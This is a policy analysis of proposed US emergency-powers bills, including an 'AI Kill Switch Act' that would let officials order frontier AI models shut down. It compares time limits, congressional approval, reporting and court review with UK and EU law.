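The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets ministers make emergency regulations when an emergency is "about to occur", but only if the need is urgent and existing law might be too slow or ineffective. American emergency statutes generally lack the condition about existing law. If the AI Kill Switch Act included it, a secretary who could deal with a dangerous model through export controls would have to use those first.

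### Which companies and which orders

The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours. If each chip runs at 40% of a peak 10¹⁵ operations per second, the threshold is about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat below the 10²⁶ in Joe Biden's reporting rules. If the price fell to $1, the threshold in operations would double. The law would still focus on the most expensive models, but a future model as capable as one covered today could fall outside it. The secretary could correct for this in the required annual update of the definitions.

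The bill applies only to a company that offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lab could argue that the bill does not cover a model it released this year or one it uses only internally. This omission is serious because a lab's staff may understand its newest model least.

The secretary could order the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The bill doesn't mention training, and a model still in training would earn no revenue anyway. The company would have to preserve the weights, but the bill wouldn't let officials take them. Any future shutdown law should keep that limit, since officials don't need a copy of a model to turn it off.

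H.R. 7688 would let agencies waive or revise their DPA regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. Those regulations contain most of a company's grounds for refusing a rated order, so if accelerators or AI models counted as critical technologies, a lab could lose its right to refuse an order for something it doesn't sell. But the bill would bar the government from using DPA money to buy shares if that left the government with 15% or more of a company.

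The EU's Chips Act of 2023 applies to far fewer companies. In a chip crisis, the European Commission can require a factory to prioritize orders for chips that critical sectors need over its other contracts. It can do this only with plants that have a special status under the act, or with companies that accepted the possibility in return for public support. An American version might cover only data centers built with federal loans or on federal land. Companies would know the terms before they accepted the loan or land, but the government could not use most of the country's compute in a crisis.

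### How long an order lasts

Several bills would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the latest, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), on August 20. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) described an earlier Senate version. A House committee approved another version in September 2024, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, 2026). A similar bill, H.R. 125, has been in committee since January 2025 (PolicySoup, *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025*).

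| Law or proposal | How long the measure lasts | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 7688, for control of the civilian market | One year | A report from the president to Congress, for up to 180 more days |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days | A law approving the emergency, then another each year |
| H.R. 125 | 30 days | A law approving the emergency, then another after two years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No limit | Nothing |
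| UK Civil Contingencies Act | 30 days at most | New regulations, which also need Parliament's approval |
| EU Chips Act, crisis stage | A period fixed at the start | A new decision by EU governments |

The AI Kill Switch Act's worst defect is that it sets no time limit on orders. A lab could fix the fault in its model within a week and still have no right to a decision on lifting the order. Congress could make each order expire after, say, 14 days unless the secretary found that the danger remained.

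Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, if Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of his term. Presidents would dispute what counts as the same. For example, if Congress let an emergency over AI-enabled cyberattacks lapse in April and hackers attacked another hospital in June, the president would call the June attack a new circumstance.

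The bill also exempts emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Chip Roy, Cohen said an emergency declared under Jimmy Carter "should not still be in effect". But Carter's emergency over Iran relies on IEEPA, so Cohen's bill would probably not affect it. The bill would also not affect an order that barred cloud companies from serving Chinese customers. The exemption avoids dozens of votes a year on sanctions that few members oppose, but it means the bill doesn't cover the emergency power that presidents use most.

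Section 706's wire power does not require a declared national emergency. The *Congressional Power of the Purse Act*, a 2025 House bill sponsored by Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, would require one for both the wire and radio powers. The bill's requirement that Congress approve the emergency would then apply to closing a data center's network connection.

Combining these ideas with H.R. 7688 could create a new loophole. Suppose the president declared an IEEPA emergency over Chinese cyberattacks, which would not need a vote in Congress, and then used the DPA to ration accelerators in response. If the DPA counted as an emergency power, the emergency would lose its exemption and Congress would have to approve it. If it didn't, the president could ration accelerators for a year without a vote. A bill that ties the DPA to emergencies should specify whether the DPA counts as an emergency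 power.

### Who must approve

Today 34 senators can keep an emergency in force by upholding the president's veto of a resolution to end it. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, an emergency would expire unless majorities in both houses approved it, so House leaders could no longer protect one by suspending the deadline for a vote.

Congress would also approve each power separately. If the president named both the power to call up reservists and section 706, members could approve the first and strike out the second. Boyle's bill allows no amendments, so members would have to vote on a resolution as its sponsor wrote it.

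The usual objection is that a president needs flexibility in a crisis and Congress may be too slow or divided to help. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* replies that the president would keep that flexibility "in the immediate aftermath of a crisis", when it is needed most. The Office of Sen. Rand Paul's *HSGAC Passes Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan REPUBLIC Act* makes the same point about a related Senate bill. The ARTICLE ONE Act would also prevent a filibuster, and if an attack kept Congress from convening, the 30 days would not start until it could meet.

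This addresses the concern about speed but not the one about division, since a hostile House could let the declaration of a genuine emergency lapse to embarrass the president. That risk seems worth taking, because the president would have a month to make his case and Congress could still pass a narrower law.

A 30-day deadline may be too long for AI companies. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline for 18 days in June, and officials could copy a lab's weights in an afternoon. An order with irreversible effects should need a judge's approval first, whatever deadline Congress sets for the emergency itself.

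Emergency regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and Parliament can amend them. But the government usually controls the House of Commons, so it can expect to win the vote there. The government did not use the act even for COVID-19, perhaps because of its strict conditions, and relied instead on public health law and a new statute.

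In the EU, the Commission has to propose the crisis stage and the member governments have to approve it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary only has to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the president can dismiss all three.

### What Congress learns

Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, the president would have to send a report with each emergency declaration, explaining the circumstances, estimating how long the emergency will last and listing the planned actions. He would also have to report again at least every six months and publish the government's spending. These disclosures would not show how much revenue a cloud company had lost or which customers it had cut off. A drafter concerned about favoritism should ask for that information for each company.

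The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on each order, naming the company and the actions ordered, but sets no deadline for the report. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the secretary. Boyle's bill would give two congressional committees the secret draft orders that presidents keep ready to sign. The committees would receive existing documents within 15 days and new ones within three days. Members could then learn whether any draft covers data centers.

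### How courts would review an order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received a shutdown order would have two days to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would be considered denied if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days. Defying the order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, though the secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing it.

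The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no standard of proof for the incident. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case over its supply-chain designation, and a frontier model could be out of date by then. Congress could require a ruling within two weeks and make the government prove the incident with evidence that the company's lawyers can see, with security clearances if necessary.

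Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a vote by Congress to approve an emergency would not give the president any new statutory authority. This would help companies that sue, because they could still argue that the statute the president invoked doesn't cover data centers. Without the provision, the government could cite the vote as proof that Congress had authorized an order to a lab, which would put the president in the category in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest.
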